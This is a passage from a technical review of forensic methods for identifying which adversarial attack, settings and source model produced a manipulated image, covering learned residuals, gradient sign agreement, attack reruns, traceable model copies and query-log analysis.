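Goebel and colleagues borrowed two other tools from image forensics. The first is a high-pass filter that adds up each pixel's eight neighbours and subtracts eight times the pixel itself. The result is zero on a blank wall or a steady brightness gradient. Suppose an FGSM attack changes each pixel on that wall by one brightness level. If it raises a pixel and four of its neighbours and lowers the other four, the result is −8. The filter therefore magnifies pixel-to-pixel noise, but it also responds strongly to the edges of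 objects.

The second tool counts pairs of neighbouring pixel values. For each colour, a 256-by-256 table records how often a pixel at one level has a right-hand neighbour at another, and a second table does the same for vertical neighbours. In an image of a blank wall at level 100, every pair falls in the cell (100, 100). After a one-level FGSM attack, the pairs are split between (99, 99), (99, 101), (101, 99) and (101, 101). A neural network then takes the six tables as input, as if they were an image. These co-occurrence counts discard the position of every pixel and, as a result, most of the picture's content.

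In the remaining studies, researchers train a neural network on pairs of attacked and clean images to produce the clean image from the attacked one. Ambati and colleagues combined a convolutional network, which handles local texture, with a transformer, which relates distant parts of the image. Judging by the reported signal-to-noise ratio, their cleaned images still typically differed from the true clean ones by about 7 levels. The study's L-infinity attacks had budgets of 1 to 16 levels, so the cleaning error was often as large as the perturbation. They note that their residuals generally showed the outline of the object in the picture.

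An error of that size would hide the evenly spaced gaps and sharp spikes described in the previous section. The training method is a second reason not to run those measurements on a learned residual. Ambati and colleagues, like Souri and colleagues, trained the cleaning network together with the attack classifier, so the cleaning network could learn to leave in the residual whatever helped the classifier, even if it wasn't part of the perturbation.

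### Why a plain denoiser falls short

An ordinary denoiser learns to minimize the average pixel error, but the classifier under attack doesn't weigh pixel errors equally. In the four-pixel example, its weights are 4, −2, 1 and 0, and the clean image scores +6. If an attacker with a budget of 4 changes the pixels by (−4, +4, −4, 0), the score falls to −22.

One denoiser removes three-quarters of the perturbation and leaves an error of (−1, +1, −1, 0). This error has length 1.73, but the score is still −1 and the label is still wrong. A second denoiser removes the whole perturbation but adds an unrelated error of 3 on the fourth pixel. Its error is larger by length, the usual measure, but the score returns to +6.

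Gong and colleagues found this pattern in real images. They trained denoisers on FGSM, PGD and Carlini-Wagner examples made against five ImageNet classifiers. A plain denoiser left an average L2 error of 9.3, but its output got the same label as the clean image only 42.8% of the time. Their method, CDD-RED, matched the clean image's label 85.7% of the time, despite a larger error of 13.0.

CDD-RED adds two terms to the training objective:

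$$\lVert \hat x - x\rVert_1 + \lambda\Big[\mathrm{CE}\big(f(\hat x), f(x)\big) + \mathrm{CE}\big(f(x+r), f(x')\big)\Big]$$

Here x′ is the adversarial example, x̂ the cleaned image, r the residual, f a fixed classifier and CE the cross-entropy between two outputs. The first added term penalises differences between the classifier's outputs on the cleaned and clean images. The second adds the residual to the clean image and penalises any failure to reproduce the attack's effect. Gong and colleagues also trained on cropped and spliced images, which reduced the pixel error and improved the labels.

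How far the plain denoiser falls short of CDD-RED depends on the images. On AutoAttack examples, which neither denoiser had seen in training, the plain denoiser restored 84.7% of labels and CDD-RED restored 94.6%. On CIFAR-10 images attacked with PGD, the plain denoiser restored 9.9% and CDD-RED restored 71.8%.

Another idea is to use a targeted PGD attack to push the image back to its correct label. Gong and colleagues tried this with the correct label, the model and the budget known. PGD usually restored the label, but it did so by adding a new perturbation that cancelled the effect of the old one. This moved the image further from the clean one, from an average distance of 20.6 to between 22.7 and 27.6. When they added the resulting residual to the clean image, it reproduced the wrong label at most 7.2% of the time, compared with 97.4% for CDD-RED.

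A residual that reproduces an attack's effect isn't necessarily the best one for identifying that attack. In the four-pixel example, the first denoiser's residual is (−3, +3, −3, 0), which is the attack's pattern at three-quarters strength. Gong and colleagues report no accuracy for identifying attacks, only one example in which they matched a PGD image to the most similar attack in a small library.

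Souri and colleagues test this more directly with REDRL, which trains the cleaning network on pixel error, the similarity of features extracted by another network, whether a classifier gives the right label, and whether the attack classifier identifies the attack correctly. Removing the feature and label terms lowered accuracy from 94.3% to 90.6% on CIFAR-10, and from 85.6% to 81.9% on Tiny ImageNet, a collection of 64-by-64-pixel photographs in 200 classes.

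The gain was uneven across attacks. On Tiny ImageNet, the two terms raised accuracy for L2 Carlini-Wagner from 58.7% to 66.3% but lowered it for DeepFool from 87.1% to 75.3%. They made no difference for PGD images, 99.9% of which REDRL recognised either way, even though four image classifiers labelled only 26% to 38% of the cleaned PGD images correctly, compared with about 65% of unattacked images. Restoring the label seems to matter mainly for the faintest perturbations.

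### How the studies compare

Dotter and colleagues trained a small network directly on adversarial examples from FGSM, DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner, without estimating the perturbation. On CIFAR-10, the network identified the attack correctly 70% to 78% of the time when all three attacks used L2, depending on the source model. With the L-infinity versions of FGSM and DeepFool, accuracy fell to between 50% and 58%.

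Goebel and colleagues compared three inputs to a network that identifies attacks: unprocessed ImageNet photographs, high-pass filtered versions and co-occurrence counts. In a three-way choice between FGSM, PGD and no attack, the network's accuracy was 91.9% on unprocessed images, 96.1% with the high-pass filter and 97.8% with co-occurrence counts. When it also had to name the attack's settings and the source model, accuracy was 92.8% on unprocessed images, 76.6% with the filter and 83.5% with co-occurrence counts. Discarding the picture's content helped the network identify the algorithm but also removed clues to the source model. With co-occurrence counts, the network identified the correct attack but the wrong source model for 75% of the one-level FGSM images made on one of the two models.

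Ambati and colleagues tested the most attacks. Their network was 80.1% accurate at identifying which of 13 attacks was used and 84.7% accurate at identifying which of three families it belonged to. An ordinary classifier trained on the same images without the residual reached 73.2% and 84.2%, so the residual added only 6.9 and 0.5 percentage points. A poor residual can reduce accuracy. When they used a Wiener filter, a classical method of removing noise, to obtain the residual, accuracy on the 13 attacks was 67.6%. Combining the learned residual with the image worked slightly better than the residual alone, at 80.1% against 78.9%, possibly because the image helps the network recognise which parts of the residual are edges of objects.

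*Scalable Attribution of Adversarial Attacks via Multi-Task Learning* (Guo, Han and colleagues, 2023) reports the highest figures. Its system estimates the perturbation in the features that a network extracts from the image, rather than in the pixels. It then identifies the attack and the source model and estimates one attack setting, all at once. The setting estimate depends on the predicted attack because a perturbation budget and Carlini-Wagner's confidence value are different kinds of setting. On ImageNet, the system identified the attack correctly 99.8% of the time.

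| Study | Choices | Images | Input to the classifier | Accuracy | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dotter and colleagues | FGSM, DeepFool, Carlini-Wagner | CIFAR-10 | Image | 50–78% | 33% |
| Goebel and colleagues | FGSM, PGD, no attack | ImageNet | Co-occurrence counts | 97.8% | 33% |
| Souri and colleagues | PGD, DeepFool, two Carlini-Wagner versions, weak patch, no attack | CIFAR-10; Tiny ImageNet | Learned residual and image | 94.2%; 85.5% | 17% |
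| Nicholson and Emanuele | Four attacks at four budgets each, and a patch | Imagenette, ten classes from ImageNet | JPEG residual | 85.1% | 6% |
| Ambati and colleagues | 13 attacks, including noise and blur | ImageNet | Learned residual and image | 80.1% | 8% |
| Guo and colleagues | FGSM, PGD, Carlini-Wagner, all at high settings | ImageNet | Learned features | 99.8% | 33% |

These percentages can't be used to rank the methods, because the tasks differ too much. Guo and colleagues used budgets from 10 to 200 levels, all above the common budget of 8, and at 100 levels anyone can see that something is wrong with the picture. They also rebuilt Dotter and colleagues' network and trained it on their own ImageNet examples. It reached 88.5%, while the original reached at most 78% on photographs. Larger perturbations presumably account for most of that difference.

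Perturbation size may also explain part of Goebel and colleagues' result. Their PGD attacks took eight or more steps of the same sizes as FGSM's single step, so a network could often tell the two apart by the strength of the noise without learning how the attacks search. Dotter and colleagues tried to rule out this explanation in their own data by comparing only perturbations of similar size, but the classes were then too unequal to draw a conclusion.

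In the study by Ambati and colleagues, the system recognised four of the 13 attacks almost perfectly: Gaussian noise, salt-and-pepper noise, blur and reduced contrast. Assuming perfect accuracy on those four, it averaged about 71% on the other nine.

Unlike the patches described earlier, those in Souri and colleagues' study could change each pixel by at most 4, 8 or 16 levels. Few of them worked, and on CIFAR-10 the attacked classifiers still labelled 76% to 80% of the patched images correctly. REDRL recognised 99.9% of these patches, but an investigator would rarely see one, since most caused no error. Nicholson and Emanuele, like Dotter and colleagues, kept only successful attacks.

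### Where the classifiers go wrong

Attacks with small budgets are harder to identify because a weaker perturbation leaves less to recognise, while the cleaning error stays about the same. Ambati and colleagues' system identified 94.5% of FGSM images with a budget of 16 levels but only 74.9% with a budget of 2. When Goebel and colleagues used unprocessed images, their network misclassified as untouched 24% of the FGSM images made on one model with a budget of 1.

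Identification accuracy falls most for Carlini-Wagner attacks when an estimate replaces the true perturbation. In Souri and colleagues' tests on Tiny ImageNet, accuracy fell from 96.4% to 66.3% for the L2 version and from 92.7% to 57.7% for the L-infinity version, but stayed above 99% for PGD and patch attacks. Nicholson and Emanuele found that L2 PGD was harder to recognise than the L-infinity attacks.

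**DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner.** Overlap between these two attacks and NewtonFool caused most of the confusion in Ambati and colleagues' study. Dotter and colleagues' results suggest that their network sometimes did no better than chance at telling DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner apart. On CIFAR-10 images attacked through one model, it recognised 16% of Carlini-Wagner examples and 75% of L-infinity DeepFool examples. These figures add up to 91%, while random guessing between the two labels would give a total of 100%. A high score for one of these attacks is therefore little evidence that a network can distinguish them unless the score for the other is also high.

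**Closely spaced settings.** When Nicholson and Emanuele added the L2 budgets of 0.1 to 0.4, accuracy from JPEG residuals dropped to 72.1%, and the networks misclassified most L2 PGD images except those with the largest budgets. Guo and colleagues tested a network that identified the attack, source model and exact setting from 300 combinations. On ImageNet, it was right for 94% of FGSM images, 63% of PGD images and 26% of Carlini-Wagner images. Their newer system estimates the setting as a number, and its budget estimates are typically off by 6.8 levels. That error is small over a range of 10 to 200 levels, but it would make the estimates nearly useless for telling a budget of 4 from one of 8.

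A classifier can fail to recover an attack's setting even when the image contains a clear trace of it. Dotter and colleagues trained a network to tell FGSM budgets of 0.03, 0.1 and 0.2 apart on handwritten digits, and it scored 32%, about what guessing would give. But these budgets raise black background pixels to about 8, 26 and 51 on the 0–255 scale, so a simple histogram would separate them. The more likely explanation is that the network failed to learn the task.

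Ambati and colleagues trained classifiers on attacks made with one source model and tested them on attacks made with another. The average accuracy of an ordinary classifier without a residual fell from 71% on the familiar model to 61% on unfamiliar ones, while their full system fell only from 74% to 70%. This smaller drop is a better reason to estimate the perturbation than the gain on familiar models, because an investigator usually doesn't know the source model.

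**Unseen attacks.** Ambati and colleagues also tested their system on attacks absent from its training data, and it assigned 57.2% of them to the correct family out of three. The families are based on what the attacker knew, so blur and Boundary Attack share a family because both use only the model's final label. Blur softens the whole picture, while Boundary Attack moves along the decision boundary towards the clean image and leaves a faint, irregular perturbation. There is little reason to expect a classifier trained on one to recognise the other. Families based on the constraint on the perturbation, such as L-infinity or a single region, should suit residuals better.

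An attacker who expects this kind of analysis can prepare for it. When Gong and colleagues let the attacker compute gradients through their denoiser, the denoiser restored only 36.3% of labels. They didn't test whether such an attacker could also imitate another attack's residual.

### Re-saved images and newer studies

None of the main results in these seven studies comes from images re-saved after the attack. Accuracy on such images is likely to be lower, possibly much lower. JPEG subtraction and the high-pass filter rely on the fine patterns that compression destroys first, and they are worst at capturing the coarse patterns that remain. Co-occurrence counts have a similar problem, because compression changes the differences between neighbouring pixels throughout the image. An investigator with a re-saved file therefore shouldn't rely on any of the published percentages.

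The seven studies date from 2021 to 2023. *Uncovering Distortion Differences* (Wang et al., 2024) builds on the work of Goebel, Gong and their colleagues. More recent progress is easier to find in the related field of identifying which AI generator made an image. Researchers there face the same difficulty with sources missing from the training data, and they have better ways of measuring it.

*Supervised Contrastive Learning for Few-Shot AI-Generated Image Detection and Attribution* (2025) uses a measure called the open-set classification rate. The classifier assigns an image to a source only when its confidence exceeds a threshold. At each threshold, the researchers record the share of images from known sources that it classifies correctly and the share of images from unknown sources that it wrongly assigns to a known one. They plot the first share against the second, and the score is the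 area under the curve, with a maximum of 1.

*Scalable Black-Box Model Attribution for Images* (2026) shows why one split of the data isn't enough. The study used five random splits of 27 generators, each with 17 known and 10 unknown. Accuracy on the known generators averaged 95.8%, while the open-set score averaged 0.875 and reached 0.918 on the best split. The classifier was worst at rejecting modified versions of known generators, which it confidently attributed to the related known generators. A classifier trained on PGD but not AutoPGD would probably mislabel AutoPGD attacks as PGD in the same way.

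### Building a classifier for one's own system

An investigator using this method should train an attack classifier for the system in question, because a published one was trained on attacks with different images, models and perturbation budgets. Attack software can produce as many labelled examples as needed, so the main difficulty is making them resemble the evidence.

The clean images should come from the same camera or upload channel, at the size the attacker probably used. The investigator attacks them through the deployed model and several others, using a range of settings for each attack. The investigator then puts every result through the same processing as the evidence, such as rounding pixel values to whole numbers and compressing with the JPEG quantization table found in the file, and trains only on the images that still fool the deployed model afterward.

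The classifier also needs examples of unattacked images. These should include clean images that the model misclassifies, as well as noisy, blurred and recompressed ones. They must all go through the same processing as the attacked images. Otherwise the classifier may learn to recognise the resizing or the file format.

Attacks should have separate classes only if their traces are distinguishable. DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner can share a "minimum-norm" class until a test shows that the classifier can separate them. Each attack should appear at similar perturbation strengths so that the classifier doesn't learn to tell attacks apart by perturbation size. For example, FGSM and PGD should both appear at 2, 4, 8 and 16 levels.

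The unprocessed image and a JPEG residual are a sensible starting point, since the residual takes one line of code. A learned denoiser takes far more work and is worth adopting only if it does clearly better on the investigator's own test images. Training each version several times will show whether a difference between them is larger than the variation between runs.

The usual test keeps some images back and measures accuracy on them. All versions of a photograph must stay on the same side of that split, or the network may recognise the picture. Further tests hold back something else:

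| Kept out of training | What a large drop in accuracy suggests |
|---|---|
| One source model | The classifier relies on traces of the model |
| One attack library | It relies on quirks of the code, such as how it rounds |
| Some budgets and step sizes | It recognises only the settings it has seen |
| One kind of re-saving | It needs detail that this compression destroys |

To test whether the classifier can label an attack as unknown, the investigator removes two or three attacks, trains on the rest and records how often the classifier confidently assigns the missing ones to a known class. As in the study of image generators, this needs to be repeated with several random selections, including some attacks closely related to ones that remain in the training set. The investigator then uses the results to set the confidence threshold. A threshold that accepts 80% of known attacks but also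 30% of unknown ones is too low when an unfamiliar attack is a serious possibility.

Results for each class matter more than the overall figure, and each class needs enough test images. If the classifier correctly identifies 95 out of 100 test images of an attack, its true accuracy on that attack could plausibly be anywhere from 89% to 98%. The investigator should also check how often each label is correct when the classifier assigns it. Using co-occurrence counts, Goebel and colleagues recognised 88% of one-level FGSM images from the first source model, but so many images from the second model received the same label that, with equal numbers in each class, the label would be correct only 53% of the time.

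As a final check, the investigator should test the attack classifier before using it on the image from the incident. A colleague attacks a few dozen new images from the same source, using attacks and settings the investigator doesn't know, and includes some clean ones. All the files are then forwarded and saved in the same way as the evidence. The investigator fixes the classes and threshold beforehand, runs the classifier once, and compares its answers with the colleague's list.

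## Testing suspected attacks against the model

An investigator who has the model the attacker used can repeat the attacker's calculations and compare the results with the image. Because the attacker may not have used the deployed model, each of these tests is worth running on the deployed model, on any public model its developers started from, and on a few popular models for the same task.

### Comparing the changes with the gradient

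FGSM moves every value along the sign of the gradient at the clean image. With the clean image, the right model and the right label, the investigator can compute that gradient g and count how often its sign matches the direction of the change δ:

$$A = \frac{1}{n}\,\#\{\,i : \mathrm{sign}(\delta_i) = \mathrm{sign}(g_i)\,\}$$

Here n is the number of values that changed. If the attack was FGSM, A should be close to 100%. A few values will disagree because their gradients are so near zero that a different graphics card can flip the sign. A targeted attack subtracts the gradient of the loss for the target label, so agreement with that gradient should be close to 0%, which is just as good a match. The investigator should try both losses.

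On an unrelated model, the signs should match about half the time. If the n values are independent, A has a standard deviation of 0.5/√n, or about 0.9 percentage points for the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image. An agreement of 53% would then be more than three standard deviations above chance.

But neighbouring pixels aren't independent. Convolutional networks respond to small groups of pixels, so their gradients often keep the same sign across several neighbours and across red, green and blue. The perturbation has similar patches, which come from the source model, so a chance match between two patches is counted many times. If both patterns were constant over blocks of two by two pixels in all three colours, a CIFAR-10 image would hold only 256 independent comparisons. The standard deviation would then be 3.1 points, and an agreement of 53% would be within one standard deviation of the 50%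 expected by chance.

Two models trained for the same task may also agree more than half the time because they have learned similar things, so it is safer to measure the baseline than to assume 50%. With twenty images from the same attacker, the investigator can compare each perturbation with the gradients at the other nineteen clean images, which gives 380 mismatched pairs with realistic patches. A few independently trained models provide a second baseline.

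PGD's agreement should fall between the baseline and 100%, because only its first step can follow the gradient at the clean image, and with a random start even that step doesn't. How far below 100% it falls depends on the model. On a linear classifier, PGD from a zero start agrees as well as FGSM does. At the other extreme, Mądry and colleagues found that PGD runs from different random starts ended up nearly at right angles to one another. If two runs under L-infinity each agree with the clean gradient on 60% of values, and their disagreements are unrelated, they agree with each other on 52%, which is a correlation of only 0.04. PGD's agreement can therefore be not far above the baseline on some models, and the investigator should run PGD on other clean images to learn what is normal for the model in question.

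If the clean image is missing, the investigator can compare the signs of a residual with those of the gradient at the cleaned image. Where cleaning error determines the sign of a residual value, that sign will match the gradient's only by chance. If this affects half the values, FGSM agreement drops from 100% to 75%. Agreement well above the baseline is still informative, but agreement near it isn't evidence against the model.

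Sign agreement suits L-infinity attacks. A minimum-norm attack leaves most values almost unchanged, so their signs carry little information, and the better comparison is between the whole perturbation and the direction to the nearest decision boundary, measured at the adversarial example. Morimoto, Morita and Ono (2026), in *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities*, have published figures that help here. They attacked adversarial examples a second time until the label changed, in the hope of recovering the correct one, and measured how directly the second perturbation reversed the first. A cosine of 1 means that it pointed straight back at the clean image, and 0 means that it went off at right angles. These are the averages when they used DeepFool for the second attack:

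| First attack | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.98 | 0.84 |
| DeepFool | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Basic iterative method | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| FGSM | 0.37 | 0.32 |
| HopSkipJump, which sees only the final label | 0.34 | 0.01 |
| LocalSearch, which changes a few pixels | 0.01 | 0.00 |

The order fits how the algorithms work, since Carlini-Wagner comes closest to the shortest route across the boundary. The gap between Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool is encouraging because the two are so hard to tell apart from the pixels alone. But the figures are averages over 1,000 images, and DeepFool's directness varies a lot between networks (0.89 and 0.14 in the earlier measurements). Morimoto and colleagues say only that the method may have some potential for characterising adversarial examples.

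### How far past the boundary the image lies

Running the suspected source model on the image gives the margin, which is usually close to zero after a minimum-norm attack and larger after PGD. Raw margins are hard to compare between models, because multiplying all the logits by ten also multiplies the margin by ten without changing any label. An investigator who has the clean image can avoid this problem by adding only a fraction s of the perturbation to it and finding the smallest s that still gives the wrong label. For the four-pixel classifier, whose clean score is +6, an FGSM attack with a budget of 4 takes the score to −22. The score reaches zero at s = 6/28, so 21% of the perturbation would have been enough. For the shortest L2 solution, the smallest s is 1.

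Without the clean image, the investigator can measure the suspect image's distance to the decision boundary by attacking it again. Morimoto and colleagues describe detectors that do this. One, Attack as Defense, counts the steps a second attack needs to change the label, and others measure the size of the second perturbation. The second attack tends to change the label of an adversarial example much sooner than that of a clean image.

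In the researchers' own ImageNet tests, images made with the basic iterative method had perturbations with an average L2 length of 0.235, and a second attack with the same method needed an average of just 0.001 to change their labels. FGSM images were almost as close to the boundary, at 0.008 against an original 1.184. FGSM is normally expected to use the whole perturbation it is allowed, but here it was evidently stopping soon after the label changed, because a length of 1.184 is only about 0.8 of a level per value and the researchers used the default settings of the Foolbox library. A small margin therefore reflects the software's stopping rule, whichever attack it ran.

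Saving an image to an ordinary file rounds its pixel values, which changes its exact distance to the boundary. Changing one colour value by one level moves an image by an L2 distance of 0.0039, about four times the average distance of 0.001 in that test, so only a large distance to the boundary is easy to interpret.

A high kappa gives Carlini-Wagner images a large margin too, and Gong and colleagues drew kappa at random between 1 and 20. A single image with a margin of 12 could therefore come from PGD or from Carlini-Wagner with a kappa of 12. A set of images is more informative, because Carlini-Wagner margins should cluster just above the chosen kappa, while PGD margins should vary from image to image.

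All of this holds only on the source model. An image exactly at one model's boundary can lie anywhere relative to another's, and a PGD image that barely transfers has a small margin on the target. If the investigator measures the margin on the deployed model and the attacker used a different one, the result is almost no help in identifying the algorithm. But if twenty images have margins close to 5 on one candidate model and scattered margins on all the others, that candidate is probably the source.

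### Running the attack again

The most direct test is to run each suspected attack on the clean image and compare the outputs with the evidence. Before comparing them, the investigator should save each output the way the attacker seems to have saved the adversarial image, including the same rounding.

Rerunning the attack is a nearly conclusive test for plain FGSM, because the right model, label and budget should reproduce the suspect file almost value for value. If the rerun matches 99% of values, the match is very unlikely to be a coincidence, though a close copy of the model might produce the same result.

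If the attack used a random start, the investigator can't expect a rerun to match it pixel for pixel, and has to compare the histogram of changes, the agreement with the gradient, the margin and the wrong label instead. Each setting needs several runs to show how much these vary by chance. In the constructed case of the twenty images, the histogram pointed to PGD with steps of 2 levels and a random start, but it didn't show how many steps were used. Reruns with 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 steps could narrow that down. Longer runs tend to leave more values at the limit, so the investigator can compare each rerun with the 61% found there in the evidence.

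An exact match is sometimes possible even with a random start, because scripts often fix the random seed, commonly at 0 or 42, so that results can be repeated. Trying a dozen popular seeds takes little time. A failed match doesn't rule out the attack, since the random numbers also depend on the library version and the order in which the script processed the images. A pixel-for-pixel match would identify the algorithm, its settings and, for most purposes, the source model.

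Four budgets, four step sizes, five step counts and two kinds of start already make 160 versions of PGD, so one of them is bound to fit fairly well even if the attacker used something else. The investigator can guard against this by choosing the best settings on half of the images and checking them on the other half. Running the same search on a few images from a different attack also shows how well PGD can fit when it is the wrong answer.

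If none of the suspected attacks fits, the investigator may be testing against the wrong source model, or the attacker may have used an unusual loss or attacked several models at once. If the attack targeted several models, no single model's gradients will match the perturbation.

### Attacking the image again when there is no clean copy

Morimoto and colleagues' results show that, without the clean image, an investigator can't identify the attack by running each candidate on the adversarial example and seeing which one restores the correct label. They made images with seven attacks, two of them black-box, and re-attacked them with FGSM, the basic iterative method and DeepFool. On ImageNet, re-attacking restored the correct label at least 91.9% of the time, and for each of the seven original attacks, the success rates of the three methods were within one percentage point of each other. On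 handwritten digits, DeepFool was the least successful of the three at restoring its own images, at 94.4% against 97.8% for the other two.

Almost any gradient method will usually push an adversarial example that lies close to the decision boundary back across it. This push may not retrace the attack's path, so subtracting the restored image from the adversarial one doesn't give a usable perturbation, as Gong and colleagues found with PGD. But Morimoto and colleagues' method doesn't need the correct label or the perturbation budget in advance, because it moves the image away from its current label until the label changes.

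Re-attacking can provide a good guess at the correct label, which the investigator may need for the gradient test if the picture is ambiguous. The guess can be unreliable for targeted attacks. When FGSM targeted the class the model ranked fifth for each CIFAR-10 image, re-attacking recovered the correct label only 12% of the time, because it usually moved the image into another wrong class. For Carlini-Wagner images with the same kind of target, it recovered the correct label about 85% of the time.

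### Inferring the source model from its traces

If no candidate model matches, the investigator can try to infer what kind of model the attacker used, which Yao and colleagues call model parsing. In a 2023 study, they trained 135 small image classifiers covering every combination of five architectures, three filter sizes, three activation functions (the nonlinear step between layers) and three levels of pruning, which removes some of the weights. They attacked these classifiers with seven methods and trained other networks to infer the four traits from the perturbations.

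The figures at the start of this report covered a single architecture and scored each trait separately. Picking the correct model out of 135 requires getting all four traits right at once, which is much harder. The next table shows the results on CIFAR-10, where guessing would succeed 0.7% of the time.

| Attack | From the true perturbation | From an estimated perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM, 8 levels | 82% | 73% |
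| PGD, L-infinity, 8 levels | 73% | 46% |
| PGD, L2, length 0.5 | 97% | 45% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 79% | 19% |

From estimated PGD perturbations under L-infinity, the network identified the architecture and activation function correctly 85% of the time each, and the filter size 88% of the time. Pruning was the hardest trait to identify, at 64%, and accounts for much of the drop in the combined score. Faint attacks were harder to analyze on larger images. On Tiny ImageNet, with the architecture fixed, the network did no better than guessing on estimated perturbations from the standard Carlini-Wagner attack.

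An investigator would rarely get results this good, because each figure comes from a network trained and tested on the same attack at the same strength. To match those conditions, the investigator has to identify the attack first, and a mistake in doing so carries over to the results, especially if the norm is wrong. Training on a mixture of four attacks improved results on the other attacks except Square Attack, whose random search depends least on the model's internals. The number of PGD steps made little difference, and a wrong step size lowered results by a few points.

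An unfamiliar architecture is a more serious problem. Yao and colleagues report that accuracy fell sharply when the source model's architecture was missing from the training data, even though its other traits were familiar. Adding more architectures to the training set helped, but an attacker can choose from thousands of public models, most of them far larger than those in the study. The traits of adversarially trained source models were also much harder to infer, which the researchers attribute to these models' weaker gradients.

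Attacks that transfer easily are hard to trace because models with similar gradients lead to similar perturbations. Yao and colleagues found this pattern among models that differed only in pruning. Their PGD examples cut the accuracy of a differently pruned model from 90.6% to 10.9%, and the parsing network confused these models most often. When the activation function differed instead, accuracy was still 50.1% and the parsing network made fewer mistakes.

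### Copies made to be traced

A company that distributes a model to many customers can make adversarial examples easier to trace by giving each customer a slightly different copy. *Sitatapatra* (2019), an early example, was mainly designed to stop adversarial examples from transferring, but it also often made it possible to tell which copy an example came from. A simple classifier, trained on 5,000 adversarial images and tested on 10,000 new ones, traced large, coarse perturbations most easily.

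Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Tracing the Origin of Adversarial Attack for Forensic Investigation and Deterrence*, designed copies specifically for this purpose. Each copy M adds a small second network, the tracer T, to a shared classifier C:

$$M_i(x) = C(x) + \alpha\,T_i(x)$$

The weight α is small, between 0.05 and 0.15, so the tracer rarely changes the label on ordinary images and lowers accuracy by less than one percentage point. But the tracer is designed to be easy to disturb, so an attack on copy i gets much of its effect by pushing T_i towards the wrong label. All the tracers are the same network with its outputs assigned to the classes in a different order, so a perturbation that disturbs one has little effect on the others.

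To trace an image, the investigator runs it through every tracer and subtracts the output for the correct label from the output for the wrong one. Suppose the shared tracer gives 0.8, −0.6, 0.1 and 0.2, and that the wrong label is the first class and the correct one is the second. A copy that keeps this order has a difference of 0.8 − (−0.6) = 1.4. If another copy shifts every output along by one place, it gives 0.2, 0.8, −0.6 and 0.1, so its difference is 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. The copy with the largest difference is the suspected source.

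With five copies and α at 0.15, this method identified the right copy 90% to 98% of the time, depending on the images, the network and the attack. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. With α at 0.05, the lowest accuracy was 70%. Examples that also fool someone else's copy are the most relevant, since the others would cause no incident there. When Fang and colleagues looked more closely at two attacks on CIFAR-10, they traced 75% to 94% of these examples.

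The tests assume that customers see only the final label, and all four attacks were label-only black-box attacks. A customer who extracted the weights could probably remove the tracer and attack the shared classifier alone. Two customers can also pool their copies. When the researchers attacked two copies together, accuracy fell from 98% to 50%, but making the shared classifiers slightly different as well brought it back to 97.5%. *Identification of Collusive Adversaries from a Single Adversarial Example* (Hu, Cheng and Dou, 2024) is a student project on this problem.

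The method also always identifies a copy, even if the attacker was never a customer. Before accusing anyone, an investigator would need the difference to exceed a threshold set using attack images made with outside models.

Cheng, Min and colleagues (2023), in *Identification of the Adversary from a Single Adversarial Example*, give each copy of the model a watermark based on a random mask. They describe one tracing method for when the clean image is available and another for when it isn't. The company has to prepare the copies before distributing them, so neither method helps if identical copies are already in use.

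### What a match with a public model means

Suppose the gradient test gives 98% agreement with a well-known public model and 56% with the deployed one. Then the attacker almost certainly computed the perturbation on the public model or a close relative of it, which explains how they could have mounted the attack without stealing anything. Defenders can also use this result to choose which other images to test. It does very little to identify the attacker, since anyone can download the public model.

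The match also doesn't prove that the attacker lacked access to the deployed model. Someone with a stolen copy might still prefer to work on a public model, or might have used the deployed model only to check the results.

Many deployed models are public models that the developers trained further on their own data. The public and deployed models may then both agree with the perturbation well above the baseline, so the investigator should compare their scores. If the scores are close, the investigator should test other descendants of the same public model before concluding anything. High scores for all of them would suggest that the perturbation was made using a model from that family, but would not show which one.

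An image that fools a model is poor evidence that someone made it using that model, because adversarial examples can transfer between models. Agreement with the model's gradient, or an exact rerun of the attack, is much better evidence. The same problem affects research on model theft. Some owners try to prove that a rival has copied their model by using adversarial examples that should fool the original and its copies but not independent models. *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (2023) shows that a dishonest accuser can use transferable adversarial examples to produce false matches with independent models.

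The most serious result is a clear match with the deployed model but with none of the related public models, because it suggests that the attacker had the actual weights. Thousands of people have those weights if the company ships the model inside a phone app. If the weights were supposed to stay on the company's servers, the next place to look is the login and file-transfer records.

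## Reading the query log

An attacker who can't compute a model's gradient can estimate it by submitting many slightly different images and comparing the outputs. *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) describes one such attack, NES, which uses the estimate to take projected steps like PGD's. An investigator who had only the finished image might well mistake it for PGD. The query log would distinguish the two, because an attacker who runs PGD on their own copy of a model sends the target no queries until the image is ready.

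### Phases of an attack

The label-only attack HopSkipJump starts from an image that the model misclassifies and works back towards the clean one. It first does a binary search, submitting images on the straight line between the two until it finds one close to the decision boundary. It then estimates the gradient by submitting many copies of that image, each with different random noise, and recording which ones keep the wrong label. It takes a step in the estimated direction and then repeats the binary search.

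Subtracting each query from the next distinguishes the line search from gradient estimation. If the line search submits images halfway, three-quarters and then five-eighths of the way from the clean image to the misclassified one, the first change is a quarter of the difference between those two images, and the second is an eighth of it, reversed. Both changes have the same pattern at different strengths. During gradient estimation, successive queries differ only in their random noise, so the subtraction leaves only noise.

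In *SEA* (2023, revised February 2025), Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz compared the first 200 queries of HopSkipJump and GeoDA, another label-only attack, on the same image. The changes between queries showed distinct phases of each attack, most clearly in their frequency spectra, that were hard to see in the queries themselves. SEA uses these changes to identify the attack.

### From a trace to a fingerprint

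SEA first collects the trace, meaning the queries that belong to the attack. It starts with the incident image and repeatedly adds every logged query whose pixels have a correlation of at least 0.5 with an image already in the trace, until it finds no more. Some queries will be missing, because many label-only attacks begin with random noise that resembles nothing else in the log.

Next, SEA models the attack with a hidden Markov model. The investigator sees the queries (the observations) but not which part of the attacker's program produced each one (the hidden state). SEA has 12 hidden states, called procedures. Four add different kinds of noise, five leave different patterns in the spectrum, one is a line search, one blends the clean and altered images, and one repeats the previous query exactly.

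The model needs two sets of probabilities. Emission probabilities give the chance that a procedure produces a particular change, and transition probabilities give the chance that one procedure follows another. SEA uses the same emission probabilities for every attack, so attacks differ only in their transition probabilities.

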